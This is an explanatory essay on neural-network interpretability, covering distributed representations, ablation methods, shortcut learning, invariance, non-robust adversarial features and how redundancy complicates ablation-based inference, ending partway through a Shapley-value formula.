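# Distributed representations, single-feature dependence, and how to tell learning primitives from shortcuts in neural networks

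## What distributed codes, ablations and shortcuts are

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cow", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the steps and the training procedure. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody decides what those numbers should represent, so the designers of a network that labels cows correctly do not know what it has learned about photographs of cows. The network may rely on the animal's shape or on the grass that usually surrounds it. What it has learned may be stored in a few of its parts or spread across thousands.

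Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network has learned by recording its internal activity, disabling parts of it to see what changes, and testing it on inputs unlike those it learned from. The results are easy to misread. If disabling a part changes nothing, the network may not have needed that part, or the same information may have been available elsewhere. If disabling a part ruins performance, the part mattered, but it may have been detecting a shortcut, such as grass in the background of an image.

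### Units, layers, directions and features

A unit, or neuron, is a component of a neural network, and its activity is a single number. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units come in layers. In the simplest design, each layer computes its activity from the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. A forward pass is one run from input to output.

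For any one input, the activity of a layer with 1,000 units is a list of 1,000 numbers, or equivalently a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units. If *h* is the list of activities and *w* the list of weights, the activity along the direction is *w·h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

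A feature is a property of the input that the network's activity carries information about, such as a vertical edge, the colour red or the language of a sentence. Sometimes a single unit tracks a feature, but often only a direction in the space of unit activations does. Much evidence supports the idea that directions are the natural carriers of features, but there are known exceptions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the idea as a useful approximation. The survey also explains why single units deserve attention in some parts of a network and not in others. Units are special directions where a fixed function acts on each one separately. The transformer, the design behind current language models, also has a shared channel that successive layers read from and add to, and nothing singles out individual units in that channel.

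Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes means a property of the input, such as a curve, and sometimes the piece of the network that encodes that property. Philosophers call the property the content of the representation and the piece of the network its vehicle. Researchers also use "feature" for different kinds of vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of internal object called features, including single neurons and directions. The difference between content and vehicle matters here because an ablation acts on a vehicle, while calling something a shortcut is a judgement about its content.

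### Local and distributed codes

Four units that can each be on or off can represent four items if each unit stands for one item. They can represent sixteen if each item is instead assigned a pattern across all four units, because there are 2⁴ = 16 patterns, from all off to all on.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the contrast between local and distributed codes its standard form. In a local code, one unit stands for one entity, while in a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. The paper also describes each unit in a distributed code as standing for a set of items, so that the active units together identify the item that belongs to all their sets. For example, if one unit is on for all animals and another for everything that flies, the two together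 narrow the choice to birds, bats and insects, and further units narrow it more.

Hinton and his co-authors showed that units that each respond to a wide range of things can together form a very precise code. Suppose *n* units encode a point in a space of *k* dimensions, and each unit switches on when the point falls within its own zone, of radius *r*. As the point moves along a line, the pattern of active units changes each time it crosses the edge of a zone, so the number of positions the code can tell apart grows in proportion to *n·r*ᵏ⁻¹. Doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. In a local code, where each unit has its own small, separate zone, accuracy grows only with the *k*th root of *n*. The advantage of broad zones disappears when many points crowd into the space at once, because each unit then responds to several of them.

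Distributed codes also generalise without a separate mechanism. A network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections of the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's outputs for gorillas change too. If each animal had its own unit, learning about chimpanzees would not affect the outputs for gorillas.

The 1986 chapter reports a small simulation of damage to such a code. The network linked the spellings of 20 words to arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which took part in many words. After long training it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, whereas a network with one unit per word would have lost one word entirely. The network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests with a unit missing, and in 83 of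 them it produced the exact meaning of another word. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the common term "graceful degradation" for this gradual decline under damage. The simulation is too small to show much about how a modern network stores information.

"Distributed" covers two different arrangements. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes them using an older example from neuroscience, in which units represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen combinations. A local code needs sixteen units, one for each combination. Eight are enough if four units stand for colours and four for shapes, so that a red circle switches on "red" and "circle". Olah calls this composition, because the object is spread over two units that each still have a plain meaning. Another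 option is to use just four units and give each coloured shape one of their sixteen on-off patterns, which is the most extreme form of superposition. No unit then means much by itself, and if the patterns are assigned at random, a weighted sum of the units will generally fail to pick out the red things.

The two strategies share the same space, so using more of one leaves less for the other. If *n* features can occur in every possible combination, the code needs 2ⁿ distinct patterns, but *m* on-off units supply only 2ᵐ, so *n* cannot exceed *m*. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same *m* units can represent up to 2ᵐ items. Real features fall between these extremes. Most are absent from most inputs, so most combinations never occur, and a network could use the spare space by giving features overlapping directions, though this would cause some interference. Superposition is the hypothesis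 that modern networks do this and so store more features than they have units. If they do, many units should be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Such units are common, but Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Switching off a unit also has different effects under composition and superposition. Switching off the "red" unit in the eight-unit code disrupts what later units compute about red things but not about green ones. In the four-unit code, switching off any unit leaves eight patterns for sixteen items, so each item becomes confusable with one other.

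### Ablation

To ablate part of a network is to fix it at an uninformative value and measure how behaviour changes. The part can be a unit, a direction, a whole layer or anything between. Neuroscientists have long drawn similar inferences from brain lesions. The usual measure is a difference,

importance of a part = error with the part ablated − error of the intact network,

and it depends heavily on what the experimenter puts in the part's place.

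Zero ablation sets a unit's activity to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of inputs. If a unit's activity varies between 4 and 6 and averages 5, fixing it at 5 removes all its information about the particular input but still gives later layers roughly the level they received in training. Fixing it at 0 removes that level too and gives later layers a value that never occurred in training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, also separates activity into a constant part and a part that varies with the input, and therefore treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence about complete removal.

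Other methods replace a component's activity with its activity on another input. Resample ablation chooses that input at random, while the matched version, often called activation patching, uses an input that differs only in the respect under study. In Millière and Buckner's example, a language model completes "The capital of France is" and the experimenter stores its internal activity. The model then completes "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activity replaced by the stored value from the first prompt. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information that the model uses to answer.

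*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) shows how much the choice of replacement value matters. A replacement can delete information that later layers needed, or it can insert misleading information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or as something it has never encountered. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the part contributed. To isolate it, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that raises the error least. Like zero or the mean, this constant carries no information about the input, so any additional damage from those methods must come from misleading the network. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something to someone, whom the model should identify as John. For the median component, the best constant did 33% of the damage of mean ablation,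 18% of the damage of resampling and 11% of the damage of zeroing. On this task, then, most of the damage measured by the standard methods did not come from lost information.

A network also tends to perform worse with fewer working parts, whichever parts are lost. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, account for this by also ablating a random set of components of the same number and type, and counting only the damage beyond what the random ablation causes.

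Removing a direction takes a little geometry. If *w* is a direction of length 1, the ablated activity is

*h′* = *h* − (*h·w*)*w*.

With two units at *h* = (5, 0) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the activity along *w* is 3, and subtracting 3*w* gives *h′* = (3.2, −2.4). Both units are still active, but the activity along *w* is zero. This deletes the direction but does not always delete the feature. Jiang (2026) gives the simplest case in *Refit the Probe*, where a network writes the same value *y* into two units, as (*y*, *y*). Removing the first leaves (0, *y*), and anything that reads the second unit can still recover *y*. A more thorough procedure, iterative nullspace projection, trains a simple readout to recover the feature, removes the direction the readout used, and repeats this until no such readout succeeds.

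### Shortcuts and core features

Rats in an experiment once appeared to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtly different colours, even though rats see colour poorly. They were smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability vanished. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the story to illustrate shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They attribute it to the neuroscientist Nicholas Rawlins, so it is an anecdote and not a published result. The rats had learned to solve the maze, but by smell rather than by the colour discrimination the experimenters thought they were testing.

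Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change in ways the intended task allows. They sort decision rules into nested sets. Only some possible rules fit the training set, and only some of those also pass the ordinary test set, which contains new examples from the same source. Only some of the rules that pass still work on data from a different source ("out-of-distribution" data). Shortcuts are the rules that pass the ordinary test but fail on out-of-distribution data.

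Their demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. A small network learned to classify the shapes by location. It passed the ordinary test, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. The following table shows how several possible rules would perform.

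| Decision rule | Training set | Ordinary test set | Locations changed | Sizes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise the training pictures | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The ordinary test cannot distinguish the last three rules. A rule that keeps working after one change of conditions may still be a shortcut, because each change exposes only the shortcuts it disturbs.

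Shape here is the core feature, meaning the feature that defines the intended task, not one that only accompanies it in the training data. The intended solution depends on who is judging, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. For a network meant to find pasture, for example, grass would be the core feature and cows the shortcut.

Researchers have not agreed on a precise definition of a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find three in use: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. They define a core feature strictly, as one that has the same value for two inputs if and only if those inputs have the same correct label. In their example, the task is to separate digits below five from the rest,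 and the digits are coloured red or green. The core feature is whether a digit is below five, and the shortcut is its colour.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a probabilistic definition instead. A spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but not in deployment. This fits a blurred photograph in which the grass helps to identify the cow. It does not fit the stars and moons, where the network used location even though shape already determined the label and location added no information in training. The definition based on failure under changed conditions covers both cases and provides a practical test.

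### Two separate questions

Ablating part of a trained network gives evidence about whether the network depends on that part. To learn whether the task requires the feature that the part encodes, one must examine cases where the feature no longer predicts the label. Disabling units on the original data cannot show this.

How widely a network spreads a feature does not show whether the feature is a shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks (2025)* found that shortcut learning in image networks was spread through the whole network. The shallow layers contributed mostly to encoding the spurious feature, and the deep layers mostly to losing the core one. A network can depend entirely on one unit, whether that unit encodes the shape of a cow or grass. It can also spread either feature over so many units that disabling any one of them changes nothing.

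## What could make a learned representation fundamental

A researcher who calls a learned representation fundamental may mean that the network depends on it or that the task requires it. The word has at least four other meanings. A representation can be fundamental in some of these senses but not others, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

### Six senses and one example

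Suppose an engineer trains a network on photographs in which nearly all the cows stand on grass and few of the other pictures contain grass. The network learns to answer "cow" mainly when it detects grass. Geirhos and colleagues describe real networks that misclassify a cow on a beach, and they note that a network may describe a green, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a "herd of grazing sheep".

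| Sense of "fundamental" | How to find out | Does grass qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by this network | Remove the network's information about grass and see whether it still finds cows | Yes, because the example assumes it |
| Needed by every good solution | Look for a network that finds cows without using grass | No, because the animal's shape is enough |
| Stable when the environment changes | Test on cows on beaches and in barns | No |
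| Shared by separately trained learners | Train other networks on similar photographs | Probably |
| Built upon by later learning | Teach the network a new task and see whether it reuses what it has learned about grass | Possibly, for instance in learning to recognise sheep |
| Learned early or cheaply | Track which features appear first in training | Probably, because large green areas are easy to detect |

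Grass is a common example of a shortcut, but it is fundamental in one sense and may be fundamental in three more. A cow's shape, by contrast, stays linked to cows on beaches and in barns, but the same network hardly uses it, so removing the network's information about shape would do little harm to its performance.

Whether every good solution needs a feature depends on what counts as good. If a solution only has to work on photographs like the training ones, the grass detector is good, so not every good solution needs shape. The grass detector no longer qualifies if a solution must also work on beaches. Even then, a network might use the pattern of the hide and ignore shape, so features that every good solution needs may be rare.

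A learning primitive is a learned representation that further learning builds on and that stays useful when the environment changes. Reuse alone does not make a representation a primitive, because later learning can also build on a shortcut. If the engineer teaches the network to recognise dairy farms, and it does so through its existing cow detector, it will repeat the detector's mistakes. Experiments on which features networks learn first, or on which features separate networks share, cannot show by themselves that a feature will stay useful when the environment changes.

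### What it takes to represent grass

Before asking how important a representation of grass is, we need to know that the network represents grass and not something that accompanies it, such as daylight. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

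To test for information, an experimenter trains a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the property off the activity. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activity, the information is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

the uncertainty about *Z* minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *h*. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can never fall below that remaining uncertainty, so a low error guarantees that the information is there. If half the photographs contain grass, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe with an expected error of 0.2 bits then shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits about grass.

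Something that carries information about a property represents it only if a system uses that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although the tree has no cognitive system to use it. Harding therefore tests whether the information is used with a form of ablation that must reduce the information about the property and leave the activity otherwise unchanged.

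Both conditions are hard to meet. Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so Harding requires the intervention to reduce the certainty of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. The same activity also carries information about other properties. An intervention meant to remove information about grass might remove information about greenness in general, and the damage would then be weak evidence that the network uses information about grass.

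The possibility of misrepresentation matters because researchers want to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. The model may have taken "waltzes" for a verb, but that explanation makes sense only if some internal state can be wrong about parts of speech. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts almost the same information condition as Harding but drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. It also objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task, which it says a general account should not do. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory and not as a strict definition, so the disagreement is partly about what each account is for.

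Grass meets all three conditions in the cow network. The activity carries information about grass, the network uses that information, and a green carpet could wrongly trigger the representation. If an image shows a cow on a beach, the network correctly detects no grass but wrongly outputs that there is no cow. The error comes from the rule that links grass to cows, not from its representation of grass. Harding's conditions can therefore help establish that a network relies on a feature, but a shortcut can satisfy all of them.

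### Invariance under intervention

The philosopher James Woodward developed an account of stability to show how sciences such as economics and biology can explain things even when they have no laws that hold without exception. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) uses the example of a barometer, whose reading predicts storms because air pressure affects both. If someone set the dial at random and nailed it in place, its readings would no longer predict storms.

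Fixing the barometer's dial in place is an intervention in Woodward's sense. An intervention on *X* changes *X* so that any resulting change in *Y* comes about only through *X*, and it must not be correlated with other causes of *Y*. Lowering the air pressure would change the barometer's reading, but it is not an intervention on the reading, because it would also affect the storm directly.

A generalisation is invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it relates. Continuing to hold when other things change is a much weaker condition. Woodward's example is "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes", which is true wherever Mars happens to be but would have been false if someone had put a penny in the pocket, since being there does not turn a penny into a dime. Invariance also has a range, since a relationship can hold under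 some interventions and fail under others.

Cows are correlated with grass as storms are with barometer readings, but laying turf on a beach does not produce a cow. The cow's shape in a photograph is an effect of the animal, so the useful intervention is on the animal. Painting a cow into the photograph would not put one in the field, but that does not count against the shape. If a horse replaces the cow in the same field, the shape in the photograph changes while the grass stays. The relation between the animal and its shape survives this intervention, whereas the correlation between cows and grass does not.

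An ordinary test set involves no such intervention. Cows and grass are still correlated in it, so it can show only that a rule keeps working under changes that preserve the correlation. Statistical tests of invariance are meant to address this limitation by comparing environments in which the correlation differs.

### Whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Networks trained to classify objects can predict the responses of neurons in the visual areas of primate brains, even though they are not trained on brain data. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) attribute this to the difficulty of the task. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Harder tasks therefore have fewer solutions, and they infer that any two solutions to a harder task are more likely to resemble each other. They call this the contravariance principle.

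Their illustration compares telling two simple geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background with sorting real photographs into 1,000 categories. Many different networks could do the first task, but far fewer could do the second, and those few are more likely to share parts that do the same job.

Cao and Yamins describe the principle as a tautology and its use as a heuristic. If all solutions to the harder task also solve the easier one, then any feature needed by every solution to the easier task is also needed by every solution to the harder one. Making a task harder in this way can therefore add to the features that every solution needs, but cannot remove any. This supports the idea that difficult tasks make some representations unavoidable.

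Reducing the number of possible solutions does not necessarily make the remaining ones more alike. If nine solutions lie at positions 1 to 9 along a line and a harder task rules out all but 1 and 9, the remaining two are further apart than the original nine were on average. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that several very different solutions may exist and that evolution may have reached one of them by historical accident.

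Making a task harder removes a shortcut only if the new demands conflict with it. Adding images of empty meadows and of cows on beaches to the cow task rules out the grass detector. Adding camels on sand and whales in water makes the task larger, but a network can still succeed by looking at the background.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the informal principle into theorems. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant converts the activity of one into that of the other. Strong alignment requires individual units to match, except for scale. A unit counts as used if its nonlinear step, such as turning negative values into zero, affects the next layer on the task.

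Their measure of difficulty is *m*, the smallest number of used units in a layer with which a network of the given design can reach a given level of error. Let *d* be the number of units in that layer. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and certain conditions on the used units hold, then

share of units in the earlier layer that match one to one ≥ *m*/*d*.

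If a layer has 1,000 units and the task forces the network to use at least 600 of them, at least 60% of the units must have a counterpart in the other network. The proof relies on the nonlinear step acting on each unit separately. If the units did not match before that step, the two networks' activities would generally no longer be linearly related after it.

A further theorem drops the assumption that the networks already agree at adjacent layers. If minimal networks, whose layers contain no redundant units, agree at the last layer, they also agree at the earlier ones, except in a vanishingly small part of all possible parameter settings. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks are minimal and whether training tends to steer them towards the exceptions. They expect *m*/*d* to be moderate or high in practice, but say that estimating it would take experiments such as pruning and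 ablation.

Minimality is a strong assumption, because a network may hold the same information in several places. Even for minimal networks, the theorems concern agreement on the training task. If detecting grass helps classify the training photographs, two minimal networks could match unit for unit and both fail on beach photographs. The theorems also imply little about how similar the networks' weights should be. Yamins and Nayebi cite a finding that harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, more alike and their weights less alike.

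### Predictive features that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. For example, one network labelled an altered picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors come from real regularities in the data, though researchers had first tended to treat them as flaws in the network.

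They define a feature *f* as any function that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it is correlated with the label:

E[*y·f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it stays correlated when an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each input:

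E[inf *y·f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ,

where the infimum (inf) is the lowest value the adversary can reach with any change in the permitted set Δ(*x*). Suppose a feature has an average *y·f*(*x*) of 0.5. If the adversary can lower this value by at most 0.1 on every input, the feature is robustly useful, with γ = 0.4. If the adversary can lower it by 0.8, the average falls to −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust.

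To show that non-robust features carry real information, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" uses a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For example, a photograph of a dog is altered imperceptibly until a standard network classifies it as a cat, and is then labelled "cat". A new network is trained on such pictures and tested on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the alterations merely exploited quirks of the original network, the new network should learn nothing useful about real cats.

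On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly when the experimenters chose the false labels at random. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, each class always received the same false label, so the visible content of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The network learned a good deal about the real classes from the non-robust features alone.

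Separately trained networks also pick up similar non-robust features, even though tiny changes to the input can reverse these features' link to the label. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the stricter version of the data. Adversarial examples made for the original network more often fooled standard networks of the designs that had learned better from this data.

The account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have constructed some that do not exploit useful features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them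 alone. By this standard, useful features must support later learning, and accuracy on the original ten classes does not show that non-robust features do.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that the features are predictive but denies that they must therefore be features of the things in the picture. He describes a third category between signal and noise, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light came from, but its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner also recalls cycling through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. During his stay the migraine predicted the forest perfectly, but it was not a property of the forest.

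Buckner does not conclude that science should discard whatever people cannot perceive. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most humans. Whether something is an artefact also depends on the purpose. Lens flares, for example, are part of the picture when a film director adds them deliberately.

Buckner suggests three ways to make progress: find out what causes each type of feature, check whether different methods produce the same one, and see whether intervening on it lets people control anything. Comparing methods can expose an artefact of one network design, but not a shortcut like grass, because the correlation is in the photographs and any method might find it. Intervention is more informative, since treating the migraine would change nothing in the forest. But Buckner warns that some sciences may have to settle for something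 weaker than intervention.

### Shortcuts are relative to a task and a range of environments

Under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, whether a feature is robust depends on Δ, the set of permitted changes to the input. If Δ contains only imperceptible changes, grass is a robust feature, because no such change can remove a meadow from an image. If Δ also includes replacing the background, grass is non-robust, even though the feature and the network are the same.

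To call something a shortcut, one has to specify an intended task and a range of environments. If a network is used only on images of one dairy farm's pasture, relying on grass to identify cows may never cause an error. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. This worked reasonably well on X-rays from the same hospitals, but performance was surprisingly low on X-rays from new hospitals, which a doctor would expect the network to handle.

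People choose the task and the range, but whether a rule holds across that range is then a matter of fact, not opinion. Two researchers who disagree about whether a feature is a shortcut may have different ranges in mind.

### Natural abstractions and the first solution that works

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world itself favours certain ways of summarising it, so capable learners might arrive at the same representations whatever their design. *The Pragmascope Idea*, an informal online post, breaks the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that parts of the world affect distant parts mostly through a small amount of summary information. Someone watching a cow from across a valley, for example, can learn its position, size and colour, but not the arrangement of its hairs. The second is that many kinds of learner come to use some of these summaries, and the third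 is that the summaries correspond to things people recognise, such as objects and concepts.

If the hypothesis is right, networks of different designs should learn overlapping sets of summaries from the same environment. A network should also predict well where the concepts it has acquired are involved, and badly otherwise. In the discussion below the post, its author conceded that nobody had yet settled whether many kinds of learner converge, and described the early experiments as rough heuristic tests.

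One objection is that once a network has found one feature that reduces its errors, training puts little pressure on it to find another. With the standard training loss for classification, the correction from each example, measured at the output, is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right label. Early in training, *p* might be 0.5. If detecting grass in images of cows raises *p* to 0.99, the correction shrinks to a fiftieth of its former size, and the network may never learn the cow's shape, however natural an abstraction that is.

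The objection is strongest when the shortcut always works in training, because even a few failures can put considerable pressure on the network to learn something else. Suppose that 5 of 100 cows stand on beaches and that the grass detector gives each of them a probability of only 0.01 of being a cow. Those five photographs then supply about 84% of the total correction. The network might respond by learning shape, or it might memorise the five photographs.

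A network's tendency to learn shortcuts also matters less when every solution to the task requires a particular abstraction. A network without that abstraction cannot have solved the task, so training will keep correcting the network. "Discrete object" might be such an abstraction for some tasks, but "cow" is a less likely candidate when the network can get the right answer by detecting grass.

Networks that learn only the easiest predictive feature may still end up with similar representations. If grass is the easiest feature for classifying images of cows, they may all rely on it. Grass is also a natural abstraction, a recognisable thing that would be useful for many networks to represent. Agreement between networks on grass would therefore fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it would fit equally well with none of them having learned to recognise the cow.

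## What redundancy does to the logic of ablation

To find out whether the cow network relies on grass, an engineer could disable a unit that responds to grass and check whether the network still finds cows. Even if accuracy does not change, the unit may have been contributing, because other units that respond to grass may compensate for its loss.

### Ten noisy units

Suppose ten units in a layer respond to grass. Half the photographs contain grass, which gives a signal of +1, and half do not, which gives −1. Each unit's activity is the signal plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A readout adds the ten activities and outputs "grass" if the sum is positive. Ablating a unit sets its activity to 0, its average across the photographs.

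A single unit is unreliable because its noise is larger than its signal. Adding units helps because the signals add up while the noise partly cancels. With *n* units working, the sum averages *n* or −*n* and has a standard deviation of 2√*n*, so

accuracy = Φ(*n*/2√*n*) = Φ(√*n*/2),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than *z* standard deviations above its mean.

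| Units working | Accuracy | Points gained from the last unit added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.3% | 1.0 |
| 9 | 93.3% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 86.8% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 76.0% | 6.9 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 0 | 50% (guessing) | – |

Removing one unit lowers performance by one percentage point. When each of the ten units is removed in turn and restored before the next is removed, the losses add up to about 10 points. Removing all ten at once lowers performance by 44 points. The 34-point difference comes from redundancy among these units, not from an undiscovered part of the network. Each single ablation measures only what a unit adds to the other nine, which can make up for most of its absence.

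Testing each unit alone overestimates the total instead. One unit by itself raises accuracy 19 points above guessing, and ten such gains add up to 191 points, more than four times the real total.

The more units there are, the less effect removing one has. With 100 units of this kind, removing one would cause about one extra error in 25 million photographs. If the ten units also shared the same noise, they would be exact copies, and removing up to nine of them would leave accuracy at 69.1%.

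Whether single losses add up to the joint loss also depends on what the experimenter measures. Removing one of the ten original units lowers the sum in the correct direction from 10 to 9 on average, so the ten single losses in the sum add up exactly to the joint loss. They fail to add up only when the experimenter counts correct answers, because a sum of 9 and a sum of 10 usually give the same answer.

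### Overdetermination, preemption and synergy

The ways parts can depend on each other are easier to see with only two units, A and B. In the following table, performance is 1 when both units work and 0 when neither does.

| How the units work together | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does half the work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either is enough (overdetermination) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
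| B takes over perfectly if A is silent (preemption) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B takes over but reaches only 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed (synergy) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The performance drops from ablating two units separately add up to the drop from ablating both only when each unit contributes half of the performance. The sum is smaller than the joint drop when the units can replace each other, and larger when both are needed. In the latter case, the experimenter might credit each unit with the whole performance.

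Ablating A, B, or both gives the same results under overdetermination as under perfect preemption. Telling them apart requires recording B's activity while ablating A. B's activity stays the same if the two are overdetermined, but B becomes active if A had been preempting it. Language models contain backups of this second kind, and researchers call the effect self-repair.

Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to define causation. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would happen with C and would not happen without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies this definition to neural networks, where an ablation tests the second condition. But suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would shatter it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, and the same is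 true of Billy's, so by this definition the breaking depends on neither throw.

Lewis held that a chain of dependences is also enough for causation, which helps with some cases of preemption. Suppose A suppresses B and sends its own signal to the output through a third unit, D. If A is ablated, B becomes active and the output survives. If D is ablated, A still suppresses B, and the output fails. The output therefore depends on D, and D depends on A, so A counts as a cause even though ablating it does not change the output. B does not count, because it was inactive in the intact network. When Suzy and Billy throw simultaneously, no such chain links either throw to the outcome.

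Following a chain of dependence can also give the wrong answer. In an example that Mueller credits to the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but it would be odd to say the boulder saved the hiker's life. Mueller expects that in most networks dependence will not carry over from the start of a chain to its end, because many units influence each intermediate one. Testing each link separately therefore does not show that the first unit affects the output.

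In 2000 Lewis revised the account so that a cause can influence how or when an effect happens, not just whether it does. The sum in the ten-unit example measures this kind of influence, and it shows the effect of every unit. Mueller agrees that causes in a network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

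A continuous measure does not always solve the problem, because the activity of a downstream unit may have a ceiling. Suppose its activity is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* starts at −3 and A and B each add 6 when on. Its activity is almost 1 with both units on, 0.95 with one and 0.05 with neither. Each single ablation lowers it by about 0.05, and the joint ablation lowers it by 0.95. Researchers also often discard parts whose effect falls below some cut-off. A cut-off of two percentage points would discard all ten units that detect grass.

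Mueller recommends ablating sets of parts, and also switching on parts that would normally be silent. Switching on A alone reveals its role if either unit is enough, while ablating A alone reveals its role if both are needed. Large networks have too many sets to test them all. Ten units have 1,024 possible sets, including the empty one, and 300 units have about 10⁹⁰. Mueller objects to simply accepting that ablation will miss a few parts, because networks may encode some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, and single ablations would then miss those features systematically.

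### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value offers a way to assign each unit a share of the joint performance. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. For a network, an experimenter starts with every unit ablated, restores the units one at a time in some order, and records how much performance rises when unit *i* returns. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

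Shapley value of *i* = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

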